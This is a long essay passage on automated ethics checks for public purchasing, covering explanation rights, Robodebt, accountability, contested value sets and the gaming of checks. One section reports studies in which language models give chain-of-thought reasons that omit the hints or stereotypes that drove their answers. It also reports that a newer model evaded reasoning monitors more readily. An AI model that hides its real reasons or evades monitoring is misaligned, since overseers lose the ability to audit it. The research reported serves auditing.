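One argument for banning automated blocks rests on opacity. Whoever makes a binding decision owes the people it affects reasons they can contest. An opaque check can't supply such reasons, so its decisions should not be binding.

The philosopher Seth Lazar defends a strong version of the first premise in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024). He argues that power over others is legitimate only if members of the community can determine that the right people are using it in the right way. Members can't do that unless the powerful explain their decisions and the software behind them. On this view, a private letter to the garment company isn't enough, because rival bidders and taxpayers must also be able to judge how the authority uses its power.

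Human committees give thin reasons too. Porsdam Mann and colleagues complain that review boards often fail to give researchers an adequate rationale or to document their reviews properly. Fuller reasons might still be inaccurate. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave people a survey of moral opinions and used a magic trick to reverse some of their answers on the page. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many then argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said. If people can do this, requiring software to report the true causes of its verdicts holds it to a standard that committees don't meet.

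Defenders of committees can answer that a committee can be questioned and held to account. A rejected researcher can write back, the chair can ask the member who objected what she meant, and a member who can't defend her view may change it or lose her seat. A language model asked why it rejected a bid generates new text that may not describe what led to the rejection, and it has no position to lose if it can't defend its decision.

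I think the part about accountability is right, but the part about questioning is only half right. The authority can rerun its check a hundred times with a single fact changed, such as the country, and see what difference it makes. A committee couldn't do this because it would remember the first hearing.

The argument also rests on the doubtful assumption that the reasons must come from the software. A sniffer dog can't explain its alert, but the police may search a suitcase because of it, and the prosecution then relies on the drugs they find. Similarly, a check may find a problem by a process nobody can follow, as long as the authority bases its block on something a person can verify, such as an expired audit certificate. The argument therefore rules out only blocks based solely on a score.

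This answer's weakness is that it can miss bias across cases. If dogs alert more often to the luggage of one ethnic group, every arrest may be sound while the searches are unfair. A model might likewise report small faults in bids from Bangladesh that it ignores in bids from Italy. Each rejected supplier would get a true reason, and no single supplier's letter would reveal the pattern. Someone has to compare many cases to find it, which is a good argument for Lazar's wider audience.

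### Whether written reasons match the verdict

Many current language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that people can use this text to interrogate a model's reasoning. A reader can check whether the steps follow and whether the quoted documents exist. But the text may not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect what produced the answer.

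In the usual test, researchers plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B, then record whether the answer changes and whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, though both models are now old.

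An even older experiment, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), is closer to an ethics check. Turpin and colleagues gave models short scenes with two people from different social groups and weak evidence about which of them had done something. They then swapped the evidence between the two people. The models often picked the person who fitted the stereotype both times, and their explanations used the evidence selectively without mentioning the stereotype.

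*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises later, more mixed findings. Written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, but it can be "performative" when the model keeps producing steps long after its answer is fixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, and cites evidence of unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use, without planted hints. An ethics verdict on a short file may need few written steps, so a purchasing authority should probably expect the reasoning given for it to be less faithful than the reasoning for a hard calculation.

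*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains how a stated reason can justify an answer without having produced it. Reasoning is faithful when information from the prompt reaches the answer through the chain of thought, and unfaithful when some of it goes directly to the answer, although the chain of thought may still contain everything needed to justify that answer. Suppose the uniforms file mentions a factory in Bangladesh and leaves the subcontractor field blank. The output "doubtful: subcontractors not named" would be true and enough to justify the verdict, even if the word "Bangladesh" had produced it.

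Newer models won't necessarily improve on this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, reported that the model's monitorability, or how well its chain of thought reveals what it is doing, was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was better able to control its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

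OpenAI's result shows that a model can improve in other ways while its written reasoning becomes less informative, and OpenAI says auditors need methods beyond reading that reasoning. The result doesn't show that Astra would give false reasons for rejecting a uniforms order. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

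Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of a network several times and so can do more of their work without writing anything down. The safety experts whom Fortune (2026) quotes are more worried that other companies will take the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps at all.

An authority can still test the reasons it gets. One way, described in *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, is to change the facts cited as decisive in the chain of thought, run the model again, and see whether the answer changes accordingly. In the uniforms case, a tester would fill in the subcontractors' names and leave everything else alone. In a separate run, she would change only the country.

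Suppose the check returns "doubtful" in 18 of 20 runs on the original file, in 3 of 20 after the names are added, and in 17 of 20 when only the country is changed. The stated reason looks right. If changing the country had reduced the count from 18 to 5, the authority would have a serious problem, even if the written explanation sounded sensible. This test doesn't require access to the model's inner workings, but it covers only the changes someone thinks to try.

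### The right to an explanation

EU law already gives some people a right to reasons. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and cited trade secrecy for withholding the rest. The information it did give her suggested that her credit was very good. The referring court saw clear signs that this information did not match the facts, so the explanation may have been misleading as well as incomplete.

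In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to a genuine explanation. The firm must describe, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data, so that the person can challenge the result. A complex formula or a detailed list of every computing step is not enough, and the system's complexity does not excuse the firm from explaining. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

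The ruling also requires a firm that wants to protect a trade secret to show the material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. A country can't exclude all trade secrets from the right of access, as an Austrian law did.

The words "actually applied" are hard to satisfy when the evaluator is a language model. The owner can describe the instructions, documents and thresholds, but if it offers the model's own explanation, it is vouching for text that may not match what produced the verdict. It is safer to report what would have changed the result, because the owner can test that by running the check again.

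The ruling now applies throughout the EU, but only to automated decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, which doesn't protect companies like the garment bidder.

Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in that it also covers decisions that aren't fully automated. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of its main elements and of the role a high-risk AI system played in it. But the right applies only to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, so it doesn't cover public purchasing either.

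It is unclear whether Article 86 currently applies. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and it is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties that the EU has postponed, so it arguably already does. But it covers only systems that count as high-risk, and the rules for deciding which systems do are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. Relying on Article 86 is risky until a court or the Commission clarifies the point.

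### Robodebt and the burden of proof

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an automated finding stands until the person affected disproves it. The scheme compared two records of people's income to find welfare overpayments. It applied no moral norms, so it wasn't an ethics check. The government began it in 2015 and stopped raising debts this way in November 2019.

The tax office had records of what an employer had paid someone, often only as a total for the year. The software divided this evenly across the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she received benefits. The software would assign A$500 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she would seem to have hidden A$500 of income in every fortnight she was out of work. By law, her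 entitlement depended on what she had actually earned in each fortnight.

Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, checking the file and asking the employer for details if necessary. By late 2016 the department was sending out 20,000 notices a week, and recipients had to prove the figures wrong. The Royal Commission's overview, which the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), lists the obstacles they faced. The demands went back as far as five years, although the department had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months. Officials had deliberately left the responsible division's phone number off the letters. Some people had moved and never received a letter, and the software averaged their income because they hadn't replied. The debt notices didn't explain how the debt was calculated.

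By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those the automated system had processed, had debts based on averaging. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

The calculation was simple, but officials kept the method from the public, and even the proposal that went to cabinet didn't mention income averaging. Some recipients got a tribunal to set their debts aside, but the tribunal didn't publish these first-level decisions. The department corrected the individual cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. The right to contest a decision helped the people who used it but didn't expose the fault their cases shared with thousands of others.

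The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review, plain-language explanations of how automated decisions work, and access for independent experts to business rules and algorithms. It also asked the government to consider a body that would audit such systems. These remedies suit Robodebt because anyone who read its rules could have spotted the error. Auditors of a check that runs on a language model would need to test the software as well as read the rules.

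### Who answers for a wrong verdict

Very few people have answered for Robodebt. The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the resulting report, found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct. One official had misled another department while the scheme was being prepared, and the other had misled the ombudsman who investigated it. The anti-corruption commission didn't refer the two to prosecutors because key admissions weren't admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence wasn't strong enough. Its inquiry covered only specific events, so the findings concern deception rather than the scheme's hundreds of thousands of wrong demands.

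That happened with software whose behavior any official could have predicted. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn make the problem worse. It is fair to blame an operator for what a machine does only if she can predict its behavior and has some control over it. A learning machine may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee, so blaming them would be unfair, and there is nobody else to blame.

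Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine itself for a war crime that the machine had chosen to commit. Since he thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, he concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

The gap is narrower for an ethics check. The authority can't predict which good suppliers the check will stop, but it can estimate roughly how many from a trial. If it switches on a block expecting 49 false blocks a year, it has chosen to impose them and can't claim they were unforeseen. It can also compensate a supplier without establishing that anybody was to blame. The gap can widen again when a vendor replaces the model behind the check without telling its customers, because the authority's estimates then describe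 software it no longer uses.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, classify AI as part of an institution's structure, like a hierarchy or a written procedure, rather than as a tool or a moral agent. Such structures have no moral agency, but they change what the people who work within them can do and answer for. Schmitz and Bryson say that AI isn't a mere tool because officials can't understand it fully enough. They also say that it can't be an agent that answers for its conduct, because nobody can guarantee that it minds punishment or even remains the same system over time.

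An institution therefore can't excuse a bad decision by blaming the automated check. When a badly designed form leads an office to turn away people it should help, people ask who designed the form, who approved it and who kept using it after the complaints came in. The same questions apply to the uniforms check. Schmitz and Bryson argue that AI in a bureaucracy need not create "ethics sinks", in which responsibility is lost, as long as the institution keeps clear lines of human accountability and its staff can verify the system's output.

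But classifying software as structure doesn't identify who should answer for it, and bureaucracies were spreading responsibility across many people long before they had AI. The condition that staff can verify the output is also hard to meet. An officer who sees only "unacceptable, 0.71" can't tell whether the verdict is right. If the authority makes her sign for it anyway, she becomes what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system she has little control over.

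The term in Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its owner. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, because she had been streaming a television programme on her phone. But federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and its failure to guard against inattentive drivers.

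For the uniforms check, each party should answer for what it controls. The official who approved the value set answers for its contents, whoever chose the thresholds answers for the expected number of false blocks, and the vendor answers for undisclosed changes to the model. The head of purchasing should answer for releasing or upholding an order only if she had the file, the reason and enough time to examine them.

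### A letter to the garment company

Suppose the company does name its subcontractors, and the check blocks the order because it can't find a recent labour audit for one of the factories. The factory passed an audit four months ago, but under a previous name. This is a false block, and the company could clear it up in an afternoon if it knew the reason.

The company needs to know that the authority requires every factory to have had an independent audit in the past twelve months, which factory seems to lack one, which documents the check had, and what would reverse the verdict. It can then send the certificate and proof of the change of name. A letter saying that the bid "did not meet our ethical standards" wouldn't help it do this. A letter giving a score of 0.71 and a threshold of 0.6 would look more open but wouldn't help either.

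The letter should say that software produced the verdict, and name an official who has checked the reason and stands behind it. That official has to have the power to release the order, or the company will be arguing with someone who can't change the decision. EU procurement law already requires an authority to explain a rejected bid within 15 days of the bidder's written request, even when the reason came from software.

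Some reasons are harder to share. A machinist may have told a charity that the supplier she works for keeps her passport, and the supplier could identify her from the details. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling doesn't apply here, but its approach would work too. An independent reviewer could see the full evidence and decide how much the company may know. The company would have to trust the reviewer, which is a real loss, but exposing the machinist would be worse.

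A block can also rest on many weak signals. For example, the price is low, the region has a bad record and the supplier subcontracts, so the score passes the threshold although no document shows a breach. The company would then have to prove that nobody in its supply chain works under coercion. It cannot do that, just as Robodebt's recipients could not produce payslips they had thrown away. The authority should hold such an order and ask specific questions. Asking for the subcontractors' names is fair because the company has them or can get them, and because the authority asks before imposing any penalty.

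Letters can correct only some mistakes. A wrongly stopped supplier has reason to demand an explanation, but no one sends a letter when the check passes an order it should have stopped. The machinists working off their recruitment debts don't know that the check exists, and the supplier that won the contract won't ask why its order passed. To find these mistakes, someone at the authority has to take a sample of the orders marked "acceptable" and visit the factories.

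## Whose values the check enforces

An inspector who visits the factory can establish the facts about the machinists' recruitment debts. Even so, two authorities that both ban forced labour could read the same report and reach opposite verdicts, each correct under its own values. Nearly everyone agrees that forced labour is wrong, but people disagree about what the ban covers and how much should be given up to enforce it. When an authority blocks a decision, it imposes its own answers to those questions on everyone who deals with it.

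### Four choices behind one verdict

Building a value set involves four contested choices: which norms to include, how to define them, how to weigh them, and where to set the threshold. Changing any one of these can reverse the verdict on the uniforms even if the facts stay the same.

If the value set contains only the ban on forced labour, defined so narrowly that debts don't count, the order is acceptable. If the authority adds a norm that workers must never pay for their own recruitment, as the International Labour Organization (ILO) recommends, the order becomes unacceptable, even if the debt doesn't count as forced labour. There are decent reasons to leave that norm out. Fewer factories meet it, the uniforms would cost more, and some migrants would rather borrow to get a job abroad than have no job.

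The definition of forced labour is just as open to interpretation. The ILO's 1930 convention defines it as work that is exacted under threat of a penalty and that the worker has not offered to do voluntarily. A machinist's signature may not count as voluntary if the recruiter exaggerated the pay, and being left with the debt may count as a penalty. The order is acceptable if the authority's definition requires locked gates, violence or confiscated passports, but not if it includes any debt that a worker can't repay by working elsewhere.

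Weights matter once the value set has several norms. Say the check rates the order from 0 (no concern) to 1 on each norm, and gives it 0.8 for labour conditions, 0.1 for environmental damage and 0.1 for cost. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the total is

$$0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.38$$

which is doubtful under the authority's thresholds of 0.1 and 0.6. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is 0.66 and the order is unacceptable. People who favour the heavier labour weight think a low price should hardly ever make up for bad conditions. Their opponents can reply that the taxpayers who fund the uniforms include people on low wages too.

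If the authority then raises its upper threshold from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.66 falls in the doubtful range again and the head of purchasing can release the order. A trade union and a small supplier will probably disagree about the right threshold, because the union will worry more about missed wrongs and the supplier about false blocks.

### Different limits for the same prohibition

Islamic finance has had to make such choices in public for decades. Islamic law forbids paying or receiving interest, but most large companies borrow at interest, so investors who avoided all of them would have few shares to buy. Screening standards therefore allow some debt, but the limit differs between standards.

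One widely used limit comes from AAOIFI, a body in Bahrain that writes standards for Islamic financial institutions. AAOIFI's *Financial Paper (Shares and Bonds)* (2021), a standard first issued in 2004, lets investors buy shares in a company if its interest-bearing debt is at most 30% of its market value. Under the same clause, borrowing at interest is prohibited in any amount, so the 30% limit is how much wrongdoing by the company an investor may tolerate. Investors must also give up their share of the company's forbidden income, in proportion to the number of shares they own.

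Securities Commission Malaysia's *Shariah-Compliant Securities Screening Methodology* instead requires a company's interest-bearing debt to be below 33% of its total assets, and it doesn't count Islamic financing as debt. Two invented companies show how much it matters what debt is compared with.

| Company | Interest-bearing debt | Total assets | Market value | AAOIFI debt test | Malaysian debt test |
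|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | 40 | 100 | 200 | 20%, passes | 40%, fails |
| Steelmaker | 25 | 100 | 60 | 42%, fails | 25%, passes |

If the software firm's market value fell from 200 to 120, its debt would rise to 33% of market value and it would fail both tests, even though it had borrowed nothing more.

The index company MSCI runs one Islamic series based on total assets and another based on a three-year average of market value. According to MSCI's *A Factor and Sector Lens for Islamic Investing*, the choice of measure materially affects which companies qualify. The asset-based series leans towards energy and materials, while technology and healthcare companies qualify more easily for the market-value series.

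Providers also disagree about which norms to include, and the norms can differ even within one firm. *How Indexing Affects Shariah-Compliant Investing*, from S&P Dow Jones Indices, shows that the firm's Dow Jones Islamic indices exclude weapons makers but its S&P Shariah indices don't.

A small change in a threshold can affect hundreds of companies. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Dow Jones Islamic Market Indices Compliance Criteria Methodology Update* (2026) lowered the debt limit from 33% to 30% of average market value and added a 30% limit on cash and interest-bearing securities. Of 13,614 companies, 7,323 passed under the old criteria and 6,360 under the new ones, so 963 became non-compliant without doing anything differently. The notice doesn't separate the effects of the two changes, so the stricter debt limit may explain only part of the drop.

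The same indices have a buffer of two percentage points around each limit. A company with debt at 31% stays in if it passed at the last review, and one at 29% stays out if it failed, until a third review in a row gives the same result. A company can therefore be excluded while one with more debt stays in. This seems a reasonable trade-off because it spares funds from constantly buying and selling the same shares, but it would be hard to explain to the company at 29%.

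The garment company can't choose which value set the authority applies to it, whereas an investor who dislikes one fund's screen can choose a fund that uses a different one.

### Six ratings of the same companies

ESG ratings score companies on their environmental, social and governance record, and investors use them much as a purchasing office might use an ethics check on its suppliers. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters' scores for the same 924 companies in 2014. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean that two raters' scores rose and fell together perfectly. Credit ratings, which estimate the much better defined risk of default, correlate at 0.99.

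To find out where the gap came from, Berg and his co-authors sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and supply chain, and estimated how much weight each rater gave to each category. They could then split the difference between raters $a$ and $b$ on any company into three parts:

$$R_a - R_b = \Delta_{\text{scope}} + \Delta_{\text{measurement}} + \Delta_{\text{weight}}$$

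Scope is the part of the divergence that comes from categories only one of the two raters considers. Measurement is the part that comes from different scores on shared categories, calculated with the same weights for both raters. Weight is the remainder. On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. An alternative calculation made scope as important as measurement, but weight remained minor.

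The small share for weight is surprising because the raters' weights differ a lot. Sustainalytics' estimated weight on supply chain was about six times Refinitiv's. The small share suggests that whether an authority counts labour for 40% or 50% may matter less than how it defines and measures good labour conditions.

Whether a rating is any use for the uniforms can depend on its scope. Only three of the six raters had a separate category for child labour, and the estimated weight of one of those categories was zero. The other three may have covered it under supply chain or human rights, but an authority that blocked suppliers with low overall scores would have little idea whether it was blocking the ones that used child labour.

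Some of the 56% that comes from measurement reflects error or habit rather than disagreement about values, though the study can't show how much. Judging labour practices by staff turnover instead of court cases does reflect a view about what treating workers well means. But whether the same person chairs the board and runs the company is a matter of public record, and the raters' scores on it still correlated at only 0.59. Berg and colleagues also found that raters who thought well of a company in one category tended to score it well in others, which accounted for about 15% of the variation in category scores.

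One response would be to make all the raters use one standard. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this because it would entrench an imperfect measure and discourage research into better ones. Their argument also counts against giving every public authority the same value set, at least while nobody knows how best to measure forced labour. The drawback of letting authorities use different value sets is that one city may accept a supplier that the next blocks.

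### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that moral questions can have true answers and that some people know them better than others, but he denies that knowing better gives anyone the right to rule. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If Estlund is right, the authority would not be entitled to stop orders even if it could prove that its check judged recruitment debts better than any official, court or parliament.

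Estlund's reason is that power over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people disagree about who the moral experts are, so nobody can claim power over them on the ground of being one. They can accept a procedure, such as majority voting, even when they dislike the result. Applied to the check, the argument runs as follows:

1. A block imposes a contested moral judgement on people who reasonably reject it.
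2. People who reasonably disagree may be bound only through a procedure they can accept.
3. The accuracy of a verdict is not such a procedure.

Accuracy alone can't give an ethics check authority, but it still matters. Estlund defends democracy partly by arguing that it tends to do better than choosing at random. If a legislature made a check with a terrible error rate binding, the result would be foolish even if the procedure was fair.

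John Danaher extends the argument to software in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), using "algocracy" to mean government organised around algorithms. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and can understand how they are made. In his view, reliance on algorithms erodes both, even when the results are good. He considers limiting the use of algorithms and finding ways for people to keep up with them, but doubts that we could do either successfully without giving up other things we value.

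This worry is serious when a language model classifies eight months' debt as bondage halfway through a tender, because nobody took part in adopting that interpretation and the supplier couldn't have predicted it. It is much less serious for three if-then rules that the authority's board has debated and published. Robertson, in a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, would go further and forbid public AI systems to make any moral evaluation. That would ban advice as well as blocks, but an argument about who may impose binding decisions on others is hard to extend to advice.

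The weak point of the legitimacy argument is the word "reasonable". The factory owner who profits from the debts will reject any definition that includes them. If his objection counts, the authority can hardly block anything. Otherwise, somebody has to judge him unreasonable, and people can contest that judgement too. Estlund accepts that the line between reasonable and unreasonable can't be neutral, but then the argument relies on a moral judgement of its own.

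Critics can also point out that judges and central bankers make binding decisions without a vote on each one. The usual answer is that a legislature gave them their powers and can change those powers, which suggests that a check could gain authority the same way.

The argument also applies more strongly to some institutions than to others. An authority that declines to buy uniforms from a garment company takes nothing the company already owned, and a private buyer may turn a supplier down for almost any reason. A research ethics committee can forbid a study altogether, so an automated block there needs a much better claim to authority than one in a purchasing office. But a public purchaser still needs some claim to authority, since it spends other people's money and may be the only large customer for what a supplier makes.

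### Adopting a value set by vote

Estlund's question has a better answer if a legislature or board adopts the value set itself. Legislatures already settle such matters in some detail. Under a law that Congress passed in 2021, American customs officers presume that goods from the Chinese region of Xinjiang involve forced labour, and an importer has to prove otherwise with clear and convincing evidence. The EU's ban on products of forced labour, which was adopted in 2024 and applies from December 2027, generally requires the authorities to prove a violation. Both laws follow the ILO and define forced labour in nearly the same way, but because the burden of proof differs, a shirt from Xinjiang with incomplete paperwork might be held at the port in Los Angeles and sold in Rotterdam.

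Both rules have authority where they apply because elected legislatures chose them and can repeal them. People may still disagree with the rules, but they know whom to blame and how to seek a change.

Boards can do something similar on a smaller scale. AAOIFI spent about two and a half years on its standard on shares. It commissioned a consultant, revised several drafts, held a public hearing in Bahrain and submitted the text to a board of scholars, who are named in the document. The hearing had more than fifteen participants from central banks, accounting firms, universities and elsewhere. A hearing like that may be enough for a standard that investors are free to ignore, but a public authority would need to hear from suppliers and, if possible, from machinists.

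A vote on the value set covers only its wording. When the language model meets a case that the wording doesn't settle, the vote gives its interpretation no added authority. The board could reduce this problem by also adopting a list of worked cases with the verdict it wants for each, including a recruitment debt of eight months' wages and one of two weeks' wages. If the model returns a different verdict for any case, it isn't applying the value set that the board adopted, and the authority shouldn't let it block anything until someone finds out why.

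A properly adopted norm can still be unjust. Most American states have laws or orders against doing business with companies that boycott Israel. Supporters say these measures oppose discrimination, while critics say they punish political speech. An automated check would enforce either side's rule just as thoroughly, so people who expect to lose the vote have good reason to want constitutional limits on what a value set may contain.

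### Enforcing only what rival views share

Another way to respect disagreement is to let the check block only what nearly everyone rejects. John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies can support the same principle for their own reasons. A utilitarian objects to locking machinists in because it makes them suffer, a Kantian because it treats them as mere tools, and a Catholic because it violates their dignity. The authority can block the order without choosing among these reasons.

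The authority could list the main rival readings of its norm in the check, which would then test the order against each one. The check would block the order if every reading makes it unacceptable and pass it if every reading makes it acceptable. Any other order is doubtful and would go to a person. For example, the check would block an order involving confiscated passports, but it would send one involving recruitment debt to the head of purchasing, because only some readings rule it out.

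This gives the check power where its authority is strongest, but it has drawbacks. A single eccentric reading on the list can prevent every block, so whoever compiles the list has a good deal of power. The shared ground can also be small. The six ESG raters had only ten of the 64 categories in common, and child labour wasn't one of them, presumably because some raters filed it elsewhere rather than because they approved of it. The raters' scores differed even within those ten. People can agree on the words "no forced labour" and still disagree about most of the difficult orders.

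The approach also favours existing practice. Before there was a consensus against slavery, a check built on shared views would have allowed slave-grown cotton. Flagging contested cases for review helps, provided the reviewers are willing to act on a moral view that is still in the minority.

### A parliament of moral theories

A check could try to combine rival moral theories instead of looking for agreement among them. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord developed the idea of a moral parliament, in which imaginary delegates represent different theories and each theory gets seats in proportion to how likely one thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain before they vote. A delegate who cares intensely about forced labour and little about packaging can give way on packaging in return for support on labour, so the outcome may be a compromise that no single theory would have proposed.

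Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed an automated version built from language models. Each delegate has a generator that writes an answer in line with its theory, a modifier that edits the other delegates' answers to suit its theory while keeping them acceptable to the rest, and an evaluator that scores answers from 0 to 1. Every answer passes through all the other delegates' modifiers. The system then picks the answer with the highest total,

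$$S(A) = \sum_j w_j\, s_j(A)$$

where $s_j(A)$ is the score that theory $j$ gives to answer $A$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that theory.

Suppose the options for the uniform order are to cancel it or to buy on condition that the supplier repays the machinists' debts. Cancelling and buying conditionally score 0.9 and 0.6 under a duty-based theory, 0.3 and 0.9 under utilitarianism, and 0.6 and 0.8 under virtue ethics. If the theories are weighted 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the conditional purchase scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.60. If they are weighted 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, cancelling scores higher, by 0.81 to 0.65. The parliament produces a sensible new option, but the authority still has to decide how many seats each theory gets, a decision as contested as anything else in the value set.

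Ouwerx and colleagues report that their parliament reduced loss by 57.3% compared with a baseline, but they tested only the evaluators. No delegates wrote answers, edited them, bargained or voted. Outdated versions of Claude, Bard and ChatGPT scored 20 short answers to moral questions under deontology (ethics based on duties), utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The loss was the sum of the squared differences between the model's 60 scores and the scores people had already chosen as correct.

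The supposed parliament was given 40 scored examples before the test, while the baseline was given none. The improvement may come entirely from the examples rather than from separating the theories. Bard's results suggest this. Asked to score the answer that one should not lie on a résumé, the Bard baseline gave it 0.2 under deontology, although the correct score was 0.9. It seems to have scored the lying instead of the answer. Ten of the 20 answers begin with "No", and they account for about 85% of the baseline's loss. A few examples would correct that misunderstanding without improving the model's moral judgement.

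The 57.3% figure is doubtful. It is the average of reductions of 35.2% for Claude, 72.3% for Bard and 64.3% for ChatGPT. Recalculating the losses from the scores in the appendix gives about 5.3 for ChatGPT's baseline, half the reported 10.6, and lowers the average reduction to about 47%. Even with the examples, the models' scores were typically off by 0.22 to 0.25, enough to move many orders across a threshold. The human scores weren't stable either. Two almost identical questions about breaking promises, with the same answer, got 0.8 and 0.6 for virtue ethics.

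At most, the test shows that models can imitate a small set of human scores better after seeing examples. It did not measure whether a moral parliament reaches better or fairer decisions, or whether the people it decides against would accept the result.

Ouwerx and colleagues also acknowledge Newberry and Ord's earlier point that a parliament's choices can be intransitive. It might prefer supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A. An official who compared the suppliers two at a time could then get any winner she liked by choosing the order. Deciding on all the suppliers together reduces the problem, but a purchasing office can't put a whole year's orders into one decision.

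### A supplier's norms and a government's authority

An authority that buys its check from a vendor may get the vendor's norms along with the software. In 2026, a government and its AI supplier had a much larger dispute about such norms.

Anthropic won a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense in 2025. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally associated with foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably retaliation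 for the company's speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation during the case.

Estlund's question supports the department's side. Voters elect a president and Congress, not Anthropic's executives, to decide how to defend the country. The department said that it didn't intend to conduct unlawful surveillance and that a contractor shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. A commander also can't rely on a tool whose maker might object partway through an operation. On this view, if the law permits too much, Congress should change it.

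In Anthropic's defense, a company that declines to sell something isn't governing anyone. The department could still buy from other companies, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it the same day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law hadn't kept up with what AI can do with the data about Americans that the government can legally buy. A government that punishes a supplier for its conditions, instead of buying elsewhere, also makes it harder for any company to refuse to take part in wrongdoing.

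The government has the better claim to set military policy, and being right about surveillance doesn't give a company the power to make surveillance law. But that doesn't oblige the company to supply the tools. Anthropic's position would be weaker if the government had no other supplier, because its refusal would then work almost like a veto. It would also be weaker if Anthropic had added the limits after the department came to depend on its models, but Anthropic said that its contracts had never included the two uses.

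The uniforms check could raise the same conflict without anyone noticing. The limits in the Pentagon dispute were contract terms that both sides could read. But a vendor can train a language model to treat recruitment debt as forced labour, or to ignore it, without telling its customers. Before signing, the authority should require the vendor to list the norms it has built into the model and the requests the model will refuse, and to promise notice of any change. The board can then adopt those norms, reject them or find another vendor.

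## How people adapt to a check: gaming, box-ticking and lost judgement

Once the check is running, everyone who wants an order approved has a reason to learn which orders pass. The purchasing officer has a savings target, and the garment company wants the contract. Both can influence the result because they write most of the information the check uses.

### Gaming and honest improvement

Gaming a check means changing the information it receives without changing what is morally at stake. The garment company could turn "doubtful" into "acceptable" by moving the sewing to a factory where nobody owes a recruiter money, which would improve the order itself. It could also get that result by deleting the sentence about subcontracting from its bid, which would leave the machinists no better off.

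The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) quotes it as "If a measure becomes the public's goal, it is no longer a good measure." In the paper's example, children from homes with many books tend to do well, so a school might use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. Once parents know this, they can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

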